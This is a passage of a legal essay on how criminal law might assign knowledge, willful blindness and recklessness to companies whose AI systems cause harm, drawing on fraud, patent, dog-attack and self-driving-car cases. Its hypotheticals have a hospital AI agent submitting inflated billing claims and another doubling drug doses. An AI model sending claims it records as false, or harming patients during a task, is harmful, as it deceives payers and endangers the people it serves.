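The court called this theory illogical. Several negligent acts do not add up to a reckless one, so at least one employee had to have been reckless. The company could still be found liable, because an earlier judge had ruled that the case could proceed on the supervisor's conduct alone. Canada's rule on negligence by organisations is consistent with the decision, because it does not treat several people's negligence as a more serious kind of fault.

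*Life Care* left open whether prosecutors could aggregate knowledge when an offence required only knowledge. The Massachusetts Appeals Court (2011) decided a year later that they could, in a case about a locomotive that leaked diesel in a railyard. State rules required a company to report a spill within two hours of learning that it was at least ten gallons. Hundreds of gallons leaked, and workers, a dispatcher and a vice-president all heard about it, but nobody told the state. The law firm Goodwin's *Massachusetts Court Upholds Collective Knowledge and Veil Piercing in Criminal Prosecution* (2011) notes that the jury did not find that any single employee knew enough to trigger the duty to report. The Appeals Court still upheld the convictions of four related companies, each of which was fined $125,000.

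This conviction depends on aggregation much more clearly than the Bank of New England's. It also seems fairer than convicting the clinic would be, because many employees knew that something serious had happened and any of them could have picked up the phone. The Appeals Court said the doctrine was unsuitable for offences requiring intent or recklessness. It applied the doctrine again in 2022, when it found enough evidence to charge a company with knowingly breaking a labour-trafficking law.

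### When it is fair to say that a company knew

Alexander Sarch, who wrote *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* with Abbott, defends a limited version of the doctrine that would apply to companies that obstruct the flow of information between employees. If the clinic's owners kept the billing and rota staff apart so that nobody would compare their records, it seems fair to treat the clinic as knowing what a comparison would have shown. But if the two employees had no reason to talk, the clinic has done nothing comparable to a knowing fraud.

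This limit answers most of the D.C. Circuit's objection, because a company that took reasonable steps to share information would be safe. But it is hard to prove why information was not shared. A hospital may keep its billing staff out of medical records to protect patients' privacy, and the same barrier will hide false claims. Sarch's version also overlaps heavily with willful blindness, so it may lead to few convictions that prosecutors could not already obtain.

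Mihailis Diamantis, another legal scholar, has a broader, functional account, in which information can count as a company's knowledge if it plays the role that knowledge plays in a person. His account builds on an argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if he relies on it as other people rely on memory. A company relies on its files and software in much the same way. On this view, the clinic could know that Dr Hall was away, even if the manager had forgotten, because it ran its day from a rota that recorded the absence.

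The functional account suits modern companies better than an inquiry into what individual employees knew, but it also has limits. Most of what a company stores goes unread and, like a notebook its owner never opens, does nothing for the company.

American federal prosecutors have been moving away from the doctrine. According to Nyquist and colleagues, writing in March 2026, Matthew Galeotti said in June 2025 that foreign-bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories". In December he said that the Justice Department did not want to hold companies liable for diffuse knowledge. Nyquist and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies, welcome the shift but doubt that it changes much, since courts had already kept the doctrine narrow. They warn that prosecutors may still treat deliberately separating information as wrongdoing, and point out that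 the time limit for bringing charges can outlast the current administration.

### Unread alerts and the AI agent's own records

An AI agent can leave far more records than the clerks it replaces. It may log every file it opens and every claim it sends, and other software may scan those logs and issue alerts. Suppose an alert at the hospital shows that claims for long consultations have tripled since March. If one employee reads the alert and another knows that consultations have not become longer, a court that accepts aggregation can combine what the two know.

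If nobody opens the alert, the usual form of the doctrine does not treat its contents as something the company knew. The jury in *Bank of New England* had to add up what employees knew "within the scope of their employment", and no employee knows the contents of an unread message. The same is true of a test report that engineers filed without looking at the results. A prosecutor can still use the alert as evidence that the company had the means to find out, which helps to prove negligence. The alert may also lead the prosecutor to a manager who told the staff to ignore such messages.

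The AI agent's own records may show that a claim is false. The hospital's agent might open a file that records a ten-minute consultation, bill for forty minutes, and even write a note comparing the two figures. A human clerk who did this would know that the claim was false, and a court would not need to combine the knowledge of several employees. But because the agent is not an employee, the information in its records does not count as the hospital's knowledge under either respondeat superior or the collective-knowledge doctrine as courts have stated it.

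A court could extend the doctrine to information held by an AI agent. The First Circuit thought aggregation necessary because large companies divide information among many people. An AI agent can combine that information without any person learning it, so the company could have all the facts and still argue that no one employee knew them all. Diamantis's account would support treating the consultation record as the hospital's knowledge, because the agent used it in deciding what to bill.

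The main argument against extending the doctrine beyond employees' minds is that companies store so much information. If every record counted, a large company would know nearly everything about its business, and proof that it acted "knowingly" would mean very little. AI systems also make things up, so an AI-written note that a claim looks inflated may be a guess. A court that wanted to extend the doctrine would do better to start with information the system used in the transaction itself and exclude information that was only stored.

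### A formula for corporate knowledge

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, offers a way to measure which stored facts a company should count as knowing. The idea is that knowledge depends on how quickly and how reliably the company can establish a fact. Every method it has for doing so gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − *e*) ÷ (1 + *T*/*R*)

Here *T* is the time the method is expected to take, *R* is a reference time chosen for the context, and *e* is the method's total error rate. It combines three rates: *a* for searches that miss records or return the wrong ones, *b* for misstatements by a language model that summarises the records, and *c* for mistakes in the final check. If the errors are independent, *e* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*). The company's score for a fact is its best method's score, and it counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches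 a set threshold.

Suppose the hospital has software that can compare its claims with the recorded length of each appointment. The comparison takes two minutes, the reference time is ten minutes, and the three error rates are 5%, 2% and 4%. Then 1 − *e* is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.96, or about 0.89, and dividing by 1.2 gives a score of 0.74. That is above the threshold of 0.7 that Perrier uses in a simulation, so by that standard the hospital knows. If its best method were a clerk who never made a mistake but took thirty minutes, the score would be 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25, and the hospital would not know.

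Perrier then fits the scores to legal categories. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a method with a high enough score, apparently even if no employee read the result, so an alert from reliable software could count. If the company had such a method, such as a query, but never ran it, it has only constructive knowledge, meaning it ought to have known. This distinction is sensible, but constructive knowledge does not normally satisfy a criminal statute that requires a defendant to act "knowingly". The formula therefore mostly measures negligence in the many cases where a company could have looked something up and didn't.

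The simulation exposes another problem. Whether a company counts as knowing something depends on two numbers, the reference time and the threshold, that no legislature or court has chosen. Perrier invented two companies and gave each the same 62 documents. One searched by keyword. The other searched by meaning and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to check the results. On four tasks, the second company scored 0.83 every time and the first scored between 0 and 0.63. But on two of those tasks the keyword search found the right documents without any errors and fell below the threshold only because it took about six seconds instead of two. Perrier had set those speeds artificially, and no court would call a company ignorant because its search took four seconds longer. The published scores fit a reference time of ten seconds. With a reference time of one minute, the slower search would score 0.91.

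Under the formula, a company can also benefit from testing its software less. Perrier recommends replacing each measured error rate with a cautious upper limit, for example by adding √(ln(1/*d*) ÷ (2*n*)), where *n* is the number of test cases and 1 − *d* is the desired confidence level. Suppose the hospital measured the 4% error rate of its final check on 1,000 claims. At 95% confidence, the adjustment adds 3.9 percentage points, and the overall score falls to 0.71. With only 200 claims, the adjustment would add 8.7 points, the score would fall to 0.68, and the hospital would no longer count as knowing that its claims were false. Perrier would treat relying on a badly tested system as negligent or reckless, but those are lesser mental states than knowledge.

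A high score also doesn't show what the method found. In one of Perrier's examples, a reliable monitoring system finds that a medical device fails 0.1% of the time, twice the permitted rate. The formula leaves out this result, which is the evidence against the company. It gives the same score as the day before, because the system is still as fast and accurate. Perrier nevertheless concludes that the claim "the device is safe" gets a low score and is therefore false.

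A company may not know a particular fact even when a good method points to it. Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 100,000 claims are false, and that a check catches 99% of the false claims and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Such a check would score close to 0.99 if it were fast. But it would flag 99 false claims and 999 honest ones, so a flagged claim would have only a 9% chance of being false. The hospital would have good reason to investigate the flagged claims, but it would be odd to say it knew they were false.

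### The hospital's claims again

Aggregation looks promising at first in the hospital case. For almost every false claim, a doctor or nurse knows what treatment the patient received. If a billing clerk knows what the hospital charged for it, their combined knowledge is enough to show that the claim is false.

However, if the AI agent picks the codes and sends the claims without a person looking at them, the nurse still knows about the treatment but no employee knows what was in the claim. A court then has nothing to add to the nurse's knowledge unless it is willing to count the agent's records. Automation can therefore make the doctrine less useful in cases where employees know less about what the company is doing.

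Where employees do hold both pieces, the doctrine would help most with an offence that requires only knowledge. One such offence is the federal crime of presenting a claim to the government "knowing such claim to be false" (18 U.S.C. 287), which could cover the claims sent to federal health programmes. A prosecutor in Massachusetts or elsewhere in the First Circuit could cite *Bank of New England*. The hospital would reply that the D.C. Circuit refused to aggregate knowledge of false claims even in a civil case.

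The health care fraud statute is harder to satisfy because it also requires a willful scheme to defraud. Adding the nurse's knowledge to the clerk's can show that the hospital had the facts, but it can't create an intent to cheat insurers that neither of them had. In *Bank of New England*, prosecutors used Murphy's decision not to file and the branch's indifference to a reporting duty to prove intent. Similar indifference at the hospital would not establish a plan to deceive, so prosecutors would still have to find someone there who wanted insurers to pay for treatment that patients never had.

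## Choosing not to find out: willful blindness

A person who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it is willfully blind, and American courts treat that as knowing the fact. In the hospital case, this could let the prosecutor show that one person counts as knowing the claims were false, which adding up employees' knowledge could not do. But the prosecutor has to prove both the suspicion and the avoidance, so it is not enough to show that a manager was careless.

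### From *Jewell* to *Global-Tech*

The best-known early American case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). Jewell drove into the United States from Mexico in a car with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He testified that a stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to drive the car, and that he did not know about the drugs. There was evidence that he knew about the compartment and had avoided finding out what was in it. The judge told the jurors that they could convict him even if he did not know about the marijuana, as long as his ignorance resulted entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

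The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine to four. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that drug couriers would exploit any rule that made ignorance a defence. Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, objected that the judge had not required the jury to find that Jewell thought there were probably drugs in the car. He gave the example of a child whose mother gives him a wrapped present on holiday in Mexico. The child may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, yet he is completely innocent.

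Ninth Circuit juries now receive a stricter instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*. To convict on the basis of deliberate ignorance, they must find that the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not convict on this basis if he actually believed the fact was untrue or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

The Supreme Court adopted a similar test in a civil patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a French rival's deep fryer that was sold locally without American patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer might infringe any patents, without telling him that the design was a copy. He missed the rival's patent. The Court could see no motive for keeping him uninformed other than to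 manufacture "plausible deniability".

The Court found that the federal appeals courts broadly agreed on two requirements:

1. The defendant personally thought it highly probable that the fact was true.
2. The defendant took deliberate steps to keep from finding out.

The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference to a known risk". The Supreme Court rejected this standard because a known risk may be far from highly probable, and because a person can be indifferent to it without trying to stay ignorant. It still ruled against Pentalpha, whose conduct met the stricter test.

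The hospital's finance director would be reckless if she saw a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the AI agent would overcharge and carried on anyway. She would be negligent if the risk never occurred to her but should have. She would be willfully blind only if she thought the agent was probably overcharging and then did something, such as cancelling an audit, to avoid finding out.

### The Model Penal Code and the English rule

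Under section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The rule does not require him to have avoided finding out. Sarch (2019), in an excerpt from *Criminally Ignorant*, considers this rule both too broad and too narrow. Suppose a courier thinks it 60% likely that his suitcase contains drugs but has no feasible way to check. He is only reckless, because he has made no effort to stay ignorant, yet the Code would treat him as knowing. Another courier thinks it 30% or 40% likely and deliberately leaves the suitcase shut. Sarch considers him willfully ignorant, but the Code's rule does not cover him. *Global-Tech* probably would not either, because it also requires belief in a high probability.

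English judges require less certainty, but the person must still have decided not to look. In *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001), a House of Lords case about insurance for a ship damaged by fire, Lord Clyde held that "blind-eye knowledge" requires a person to at least suspect a truth that they do not want to know and refuse to investigate. Lord Scott compared it to Nelson at the battle of Copenhagen, who put his telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing what he knew was there.

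That was a civil case. *Knowledge by any other name* (Child, 2021) identifies *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange Ltd and Another* (1986) as the leading English criminal authority. A company and its director had let premises to a tenant who ran an unlicensed sex establishment there. The council had not shown that the director knew there was no licence, and the House of Lords upheld the acquittals. Lord Bridge accepted that a court may infer knowledge from evidence that a defendant deliberately shut his eyes to the obvious. On that approach, knowledge must still be proved, and avoidance is evidence of it.

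### Why ignorance may count as knowledge

The usual justification for treating willful blindness as knowledge is that the willfully blind person is as much to blame as someone who knows. Sarch imagines the chief executive of a car company who suspects that his managers are doctoring emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead and never to mention the subject again. He seems to deserve no better treatment than a chief executive who knew about the doctoring but was otherwise identical.

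A willfully blind defendant has to be compared with an otherwise identical person who acted knowingly. A secretary whose domineering boss bullies her into knowingly helping with his fraud may be guilty without being very blameworthy. If being as blameworthy as she is were enough to convict anyone, Sarch points out, courts could convict a slightly careless accountant of knowingly helping with a client's fraud.

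According to Greenberg's *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch holds that a person who suspects a fact acquires a duty to inform herself reasonably about it, and that her willful ignorance is as bad as knowledge only if she culpably breaches that duty. She need not investigate if doing so would be too harmful or costly. So patients' privacy might justify keeping billing clerks out of medical records, but it would hardly justify refusing to let a doctor audit a sample.

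Some federal appeals courts also require a motive: the defendant must have stayed ignorant in order to have a defence if caught. Sarch and the Ninth Circuit reject this requirement. It would make a large difference in AI cases, because people who skip a check often just want to save time or money, and that motive would not meet it.

The main objection is that the rule allows people to be convicted of crimes that require knowledge when they did not have it. Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, was the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*. He argued that someone can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false, and that legislatures, not judges, should decide whether such a person deserves the same treatment as someone who knows. He also complained that the Court seemed to be approving the doctrine for all federal crimes that require knowledge without hearing from criminal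 defence lawyers.

Child raises another problem with Sarch's version. Someone about to set fire to a building who is unsure whether it is empty can nearly always check first. If failing to check turns recklessness into knowledge, she might count as knowing that people were inside unless she had searched every room. *Global-Tech* largely avoids this result by requiring her to believe there is a high probability that people are inside. Child also thinks that equal blame does not justify replacing one mental state with another, because an offence should describe the wrong the person actually did.

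Greenberg suggests a simpler justification, that ignorance excuses people only when it explains what they did. A driver who runs over a neighbour's dog because he didn't know it was asleep under his car has an excuse. If he fails to notice the dog because he is blind drunk, drink rather than ignorance explains the accident. Likewise, when a shopkeeper buys suspiciously cheap trainers without asking questions, the wish for a quick profit explains the purchase. On this view, it matters whether the finance director would have stopped the AI agent had she known about the false claims. If so, her ignorance explains why it kept running.

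Willful blindness can substitute only for knowledge. Sarch argues that no form of culpable ignorance should by itself count as purpose, so the doctrine would not help a prosecutor prove that a spoofer intended to cancel orders. In the hospital example, willful blindness, like collective knowledge, fits the false-claims offence better than health care fraud.

### Five decisions about the billing system

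It matters which fact the finance director believed to be highly probable. If she thinks one claim in ten is inflated, she is practically certain that the hospital is sending some false claims, but she also thinks any particular claim is probably honest. If the charge concerns particular claims, the defence will say she never believed those were probably false. A prosecutor would do better with a group of claims she had special reason to doubt, such as forty-minute consultations with a doctor who saw fifty patients that day.

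If the hospital starts using the AI agent without checking a sample of its claims, this alone does not prove that the director believed the claims were probably false or that she deliberately avoided finding out. She may have assumed that the system worked. Even if she had read that AI agents sometimes break rules, that would show that she knew of a risk, not that she believed these claims were probably false. But if a doctor tells her that the bills cannot be right, she thinks he is probably correct, and she cancels an audit planned for the following week, a jury could find both the belief and the avoidance. In a court that applies the motive requirement, she might still avoid a finding of willful blindness by showing that she cancelled the audit to save money.

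**Switching off logging.** Logs take up storage and may contain medical details, so a hospital can have good reasons to keep few of them. Deciding to limit logging before launch, when nobody suspects anything, is not evidence that the director believed the claims were false. If she orders logging stopped two days after the doctor's complaint, that is an unusually clear act of avoidance, and the timing is evidence of what she believed. The missing logs may also make it harder to prove that the claims were false, although investigators could still compare the bills with patients' records.

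**Not reading alerts.** If a billing manager receives 300 alerts a day, nearly all of them false alarms, and stops opening them because she is tired of them, she is careless. She would be willfully blind if she read the first few, concluded that the AI agent was probably inflating bills, and set her email to archive the rest unread. The case is less clear if she suspects the truth and simply leaves the alerts unopened. She could argue that she never took the "deliberate actions" that *Global-Tech* refers to. Sarch thinks that a deliberate failure to take reasonably available steps is enough, and opening an email is an easy step.

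**Keeping lawyers away from results** is the closest to Pentalpha's conduct. Suppose the director asks a lawyer to approve the billing system but leaves out the doctor's complaint, so the lawyer has no reason to examine the claims. The complaint helps to prove her belief, and withholding it is avoidance because an informed lawyer would probably have told her the truth. If she has already read test results showing that the claims are false, she knows they are false, and the prosecutor does not need the doctrine. Companies often send sensitive test results through their lawyers to keep them confidential, which is not avoidance if the people responsible for the system still learn the results.

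**Buying a system that cannot be inspected.** A hospital that chooses a sealed product because it is cheaper or more accurate than its rivals has no particular belief about false claims and is not trying to avoid learning anything. But suppose the seller promises 30% more income from the same patients, and the director thinks this is probably possible only by overcharging. If she rejects a similar product because it would show her the reason for each code, she has deliberately kept herself from finding out. Proving why she rejected it would probably take an email or a witness.

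AI may make that kind of proof easier to find. Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement* (2026) also discusses a recent Delaware case in which the court cited both the official minutes and AI-generated transcripts of board meetings when it assessed the directors' motives. Such a transcript could record a director's remark that she would rather not know, which the minutes might omit.

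### Opaque models

Gervais and Nay observe that the decision processes of modern AI systems are opaque even to their designers. Using such a system is not in itself willful blindness; otherwise, nearly every company that uses AI would be willfully blind. A company can fail to understand how a model works without believing that the model is probably breaking the law, and it has not avoided an explanation that nobody could have given it. On Sarch's account, a person who suspects wrongdoing but has no feasible way to investigate is at most reckless.

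The Model Penal Code could lead to a different result because it does not require that the person avoided learning the truth. If a director thought a system was probably filing false claims but had no way to check it, she would count as knowing that the claims were false, unless she actually believed they were true.

It will usually be possible to check an opaque model's output. The hospital can compare a billing code with the patient's treatment without understanding why the model chose that code. If the director suspects overcharging and refuses to allow that comparison, she has a weak defense in arguing that nobody can read the model's numerical weights.

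### Prosecutors' guidance so far

No known case or official guidance from 2025 or 2026 applies willful blindness to an AI system. The closest is Just Security's guide for lawyers, which suggests that when a model causes harm its developer did not intend, the main issue will be whether the developer's response to known risks amounted to recklessness or willful blindness. The guide cautions that developers who suppress internal warnings may expose themselves to prosecution, but describes the overall risk to them as low for now.

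In November 2026, the US Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases. According to Sidley, the founding memorandum imposes no compliance obligations on companies, although a senior official spoke of ensuring that they exercise "vigorous internal controls". Such controls produce information that can create a legal problem for the company.

### The incentive not to test

Suppose two hospitals use the same AI agent, and it inflates 8% of the billing claims at each. The first audits 1,000 claims, finds about 80 false ones and keeps the agent running while it looks for a solution. Its managers know they are sending false claims, and the audit report is evidence against them. The second hospital has never checked. Its managers may be negligent, or reckless if they saw the risk, but they are harder to convict of an offence that requires knowledge.

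The doctrine of willful blindness is meant to remove the advantage of staying ignorant, but it applies only to people who already have a strong suspicion. A company that never runs any tests may never form that suspicion. The doctrine therefore gives companies more reason not to cancel an investigation than to begin one.

The first hospital could have protected itself by checking every claim by hand until it had fixed the system. Its managers are exposed to a charge of knowingly sending false claims because the hospital carried on after the audit, not because it did the audit. Just Security therefore recommends risk assessment and continuous improvement as the best protection. This is good advice for a company that will act on bad results. It is less persuasive for the companies whose tests matter most, those that cannot afford to switch the system off.

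One possible answer is to count more kinds of ignorance as knowledge. Sarch argues, in the book and in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, that courts should sometimes do this when a person stays ignorant recklessly rather than deliberately. In the book he limits this to people who repeatedly stay ignorant in this way and are as blameworthy as if they had known. A hospital that postponed its audit every quarter despite recurring complaints might qualify. Sarch's approach would reduce the incentive to stay ignorant, but it would strengthen Child's objection, because courts would convict even more people for knowing things they did not know.

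Legislatures could instead punish the failure to check, either through offences of recklessness or by making a company liable unless it took reasonable precautions. The second hospital would then have a reason to run its first audit, and any conviction would be for what it did wrong. Prosecutors could also treat companies more leniently if they test, report what they find and stop the harm. Without the last condition, a company could earn leniency by reporting harm while letting it continue.

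### One employee's suspicion and another's avoidance

Suppose a hospital's billing manager strongly suspects that the claims are false but says nothing. Meanwhile, the head of IT, who suspects nothing, switches off the logs to save money. Neither is willfully blind, because only the manager has the required belief and only the head of IT has taken a step that keeps the hospital ignorant.

An American court would probably refuse to combine the manager's suspicion with the head of IT's decision to switch off the logs. Under *respondeat superior*, one employee must satisfy every element of the offence, and the courts that accept collective knowledge mostly combine facts known to different employees rather than parts of a guilty state of mind. *Bank of New England*, with its "flagrant organizational indifference", is the best authority for a prosecutor who wants to go further. But the head of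 IT did not switch off the logs to avoid learning about false claims, so adding the manager's suspicion would treat an innocent cost saving as a deliberate effort not to know.

The case is stronger if the two decisions are connected. If the manager asks the head of IT to switch off the logs so that she won't have to see them, she both holds the belief and avoids confirming it, even though someone else switches them off. If she asks in order to keep the finance director from finding out, Sarch's limited version of collective knowledge would cover the hospital. That extension of existing law may be unnecessary, because the manager may be willfully blind herself and, if she helped send the claims, her guilt could be attributed to an American hospital company in the usual way.

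In England, the suspicion would have to be held by someone more senior. Lord Clyde looked for it among the people whose states of mind counted as the shipowner's and found none. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, the prosecutor would have to prove that a senior manager had committed the whole offence, so a junior clerk's suspicion could not make up for a director's lack of it.

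## Reckless and negligent deployment

A manager who suspects that an AI agent is dangerous and keeps it running may be reckless, even if she took no step to stay ignorant and so was not willfully blind. Recklessness is enough for some serious crimes. On this theory, the crime is a human decision to release a dangerous system or leave it switched on. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the system had a state of mind, just as they wouldn't for a crane that a foreman used with a frayed cable. Recklessness is therefore the most natural charge when an AI agent kills or injures someone and nobody wanted it to.

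### The parts of the case

Suppose the hospital has a second AI agent that renews prescriptions and adjusts doses. In a trial run it misreads some laboratory results and doubles the dose of a blood thinner. The medical director launches it anyway, and a patient bleeds to death. To convict her of manslaughter, a prosecutor must prove that she was aware of the risk, that it was substantial and unjustifiable, and that her decision caused the death.

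Recklessness, unlike negligence, requires awareness of the risk. The director had that awareness if she read the trial report, but if she received it and didn't read it, she is probably negligent at most.

Jurors decide whether a risk is substantial by weighing the likelihood of the harm together with its gravity, not by applying a fixed percentage, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of death may be substantial when the same chance of a late bill is not. Software complicates this because one decision can apply to very many cases. If one prescription in 50,000 is dangerous, a small hospital that issues 20 a day can expect a dangerous one about every seven years. A national chain that issues 100,000 a day can expect two every day. The chain's director is then practically certain that the system will endanger patients, which sounds more like knowledge than recklessness. But the head of any large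 car company is equally certain that some of its cars will kill people, and nobody prosecutes her for that alone.

The car company differs from a criminal mainly in that its risk is justified. The chain's risk may be justified too. If its doctors make a dangerous mistake in one prescription in 20,000, the AI agent is a large improvement on them. The comparison should also include the precautions that were available. If a pharmacist could have checked every doubled dose in a few seconds, the director needs a good reason for having skipped that check, however well the system performs on average. The Model Penal Code also requires that ignoring the risk be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would have behaved, so a debatable choice is not enough.

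Causation is simple if the doubled dose killed the patient. It becomes harder if a nurse saw the dose, thought it odd and gave it anyway, because the defence will blame her.

The prosecutor also needs an offence for which recklessness is enough, such as manslaughter or reckless endangerment. Under the Code, reckless endangerment covers conduct that may put someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. Fraud usually requires more than recklessness, so a prosecutor who can prove only recklessness could convict the medical director but not the finance director. Under the CFAA, the main US law against computer intrusion, recklessness is enough only for damage that follows an intentional break-in.

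Many civil-law countries have no separate category of recklessness and recognise only intent and negligence. They treat part of what Americans call recklessness as a form of intent known as *dolus eventualis*, in which a person knows the harm may happen and accepts it. Someone who sees the same danger but unreasonably trusts that the harm won't happen is only consciously negligent. The medical director would have *dolus eventualis* if she had accepted that a patient might die, and conscious negligence if she had assumed that the nurses would catch the errors. It is hard to prove which of these she thought, but the distinction matters because *dolus eventualis* can meet the intent requirement of some offences for which American recklessness would not be enough.

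International criminal law is divided on the same point. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) imagines a general who deploys an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and the weapon destroys a school. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians, so the general could be guilty under that approach. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, so the general might escape conviction there. Negligence is generally not enough for war crimes, and Coco notes that this could protect developers who merely failed to test the weapon properly.

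### The Pinto and the dogs

Prosecutors have tried this theory against a manufacturer before. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three passengers. According to Just Security, the prosecutors alleged that executives knew about a flaw in the car's design and ignored the danger to save money. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

Just Security reads the acquittal as a sign that the bar for conviction is high. One jury's verdict cannot show how high, but it suggests a difficulty that will recur in AI cases. Every manufacturer gives up some safety to keep its product affordable, so jurors have to decide that a particular compromise was much worse than the ones they accept when they buy a car.

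*People v. Knoller*, a California case, concerned two large dogs. A dog is a closer analogy to an AI agent than a fuel tank is because, like an agent, it chooses its own actions and cannot stand trial. Marjorie Knoller had heard that the dogs had killed livestock, and neighbours and professionals had advised her to muzzle and train them. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 incidents, and Knoller admitted that she was not strong enough to control them. She still walked them unmuzzled through her apartment building, where they killed a neighbour.

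A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter. The courts then disagreed about how much danger she had to be aware of to be guilty of murder. The trial judge thought murder required her to have known that death was highly probable, and ordered a new trial on that charge. The Court of Appeal thought it was enough that she had consciously disregarded a risk of serious injury. The California Supreme Court took a position between the two, requiring "no more, and no less" than awareness that she was endangering another person's life.

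The evidence against Knoller was unusually direct. She had personally received warnings about these two dogs, and a muzzle would have cost very little. A deployer would be in a similar position if its own AI agent had caused 30 recorded incidents that an obvious restriction would have prevented. A deployer that has only read that AI agents sometimes break rules is more like someone who knows only that big dogs sometimes bite.

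### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What happened |
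|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, at 44 mph; the system predicted no collision |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | The system assumed that the object was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Still no predicted collision |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Still no predicted collision |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer around it |
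| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The system detected an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | An alert sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez took the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

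Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not just to reduce its severity.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

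Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. It could review video of its operators but rarely did. The NTSB found that the company's inadequate safety culture contributed to her prolonged distraction.

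Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from another county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had once partnered with Uber (ABC15, *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*). In March 2019 she announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). She wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019).

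Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness rather than negligence, but it does not require a death.

A prosecutor could have used much of the same evidence against Uber. Pedestrians sometimes cross roads away from crosswalks. People tend to stop paying attention when they watch a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed. Negligent homicide requires only criminal negligence, so the prosecutor would not have had to prove that anyone at Uber had thought about these risks.

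But Uber would have had good answers. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and the test car did not hit a pedestrian in any of them. Uber had technical reasons for the delay and for switching off the Volvo's brakes. The law also requires only one attentive driver in an ordinary car. If different people had made these choices, a prosecutor might also have had to add up their carelessness, as Massachusetts prosecutors tried to do in the nursing-home case.

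Just Security takes the decision as a sign that developers are hard to prosecute unless a harm was clearly foreseeable or they disregarded a known risk. This may be right, but Polk did not say so, and it was easy to foresee that an operator might stop watching the road.

### Two Tesla drivers

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that Riad appeared to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash while using a partly automated driving system.

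The defendant in *People v. Riad* pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, accepting the convictions without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison. According to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*, the judge gave him two years' probation, 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, among other conditions.

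Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) reports that on the day the court announced how much restitution Riad owed, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to fix a defective system meant to ensure that drivers paid attention while using Autopilot. The defect suggests that someone other than Riad had failed to guard against inattention, though it does not excuse a driver who goes through a red light at that speed.

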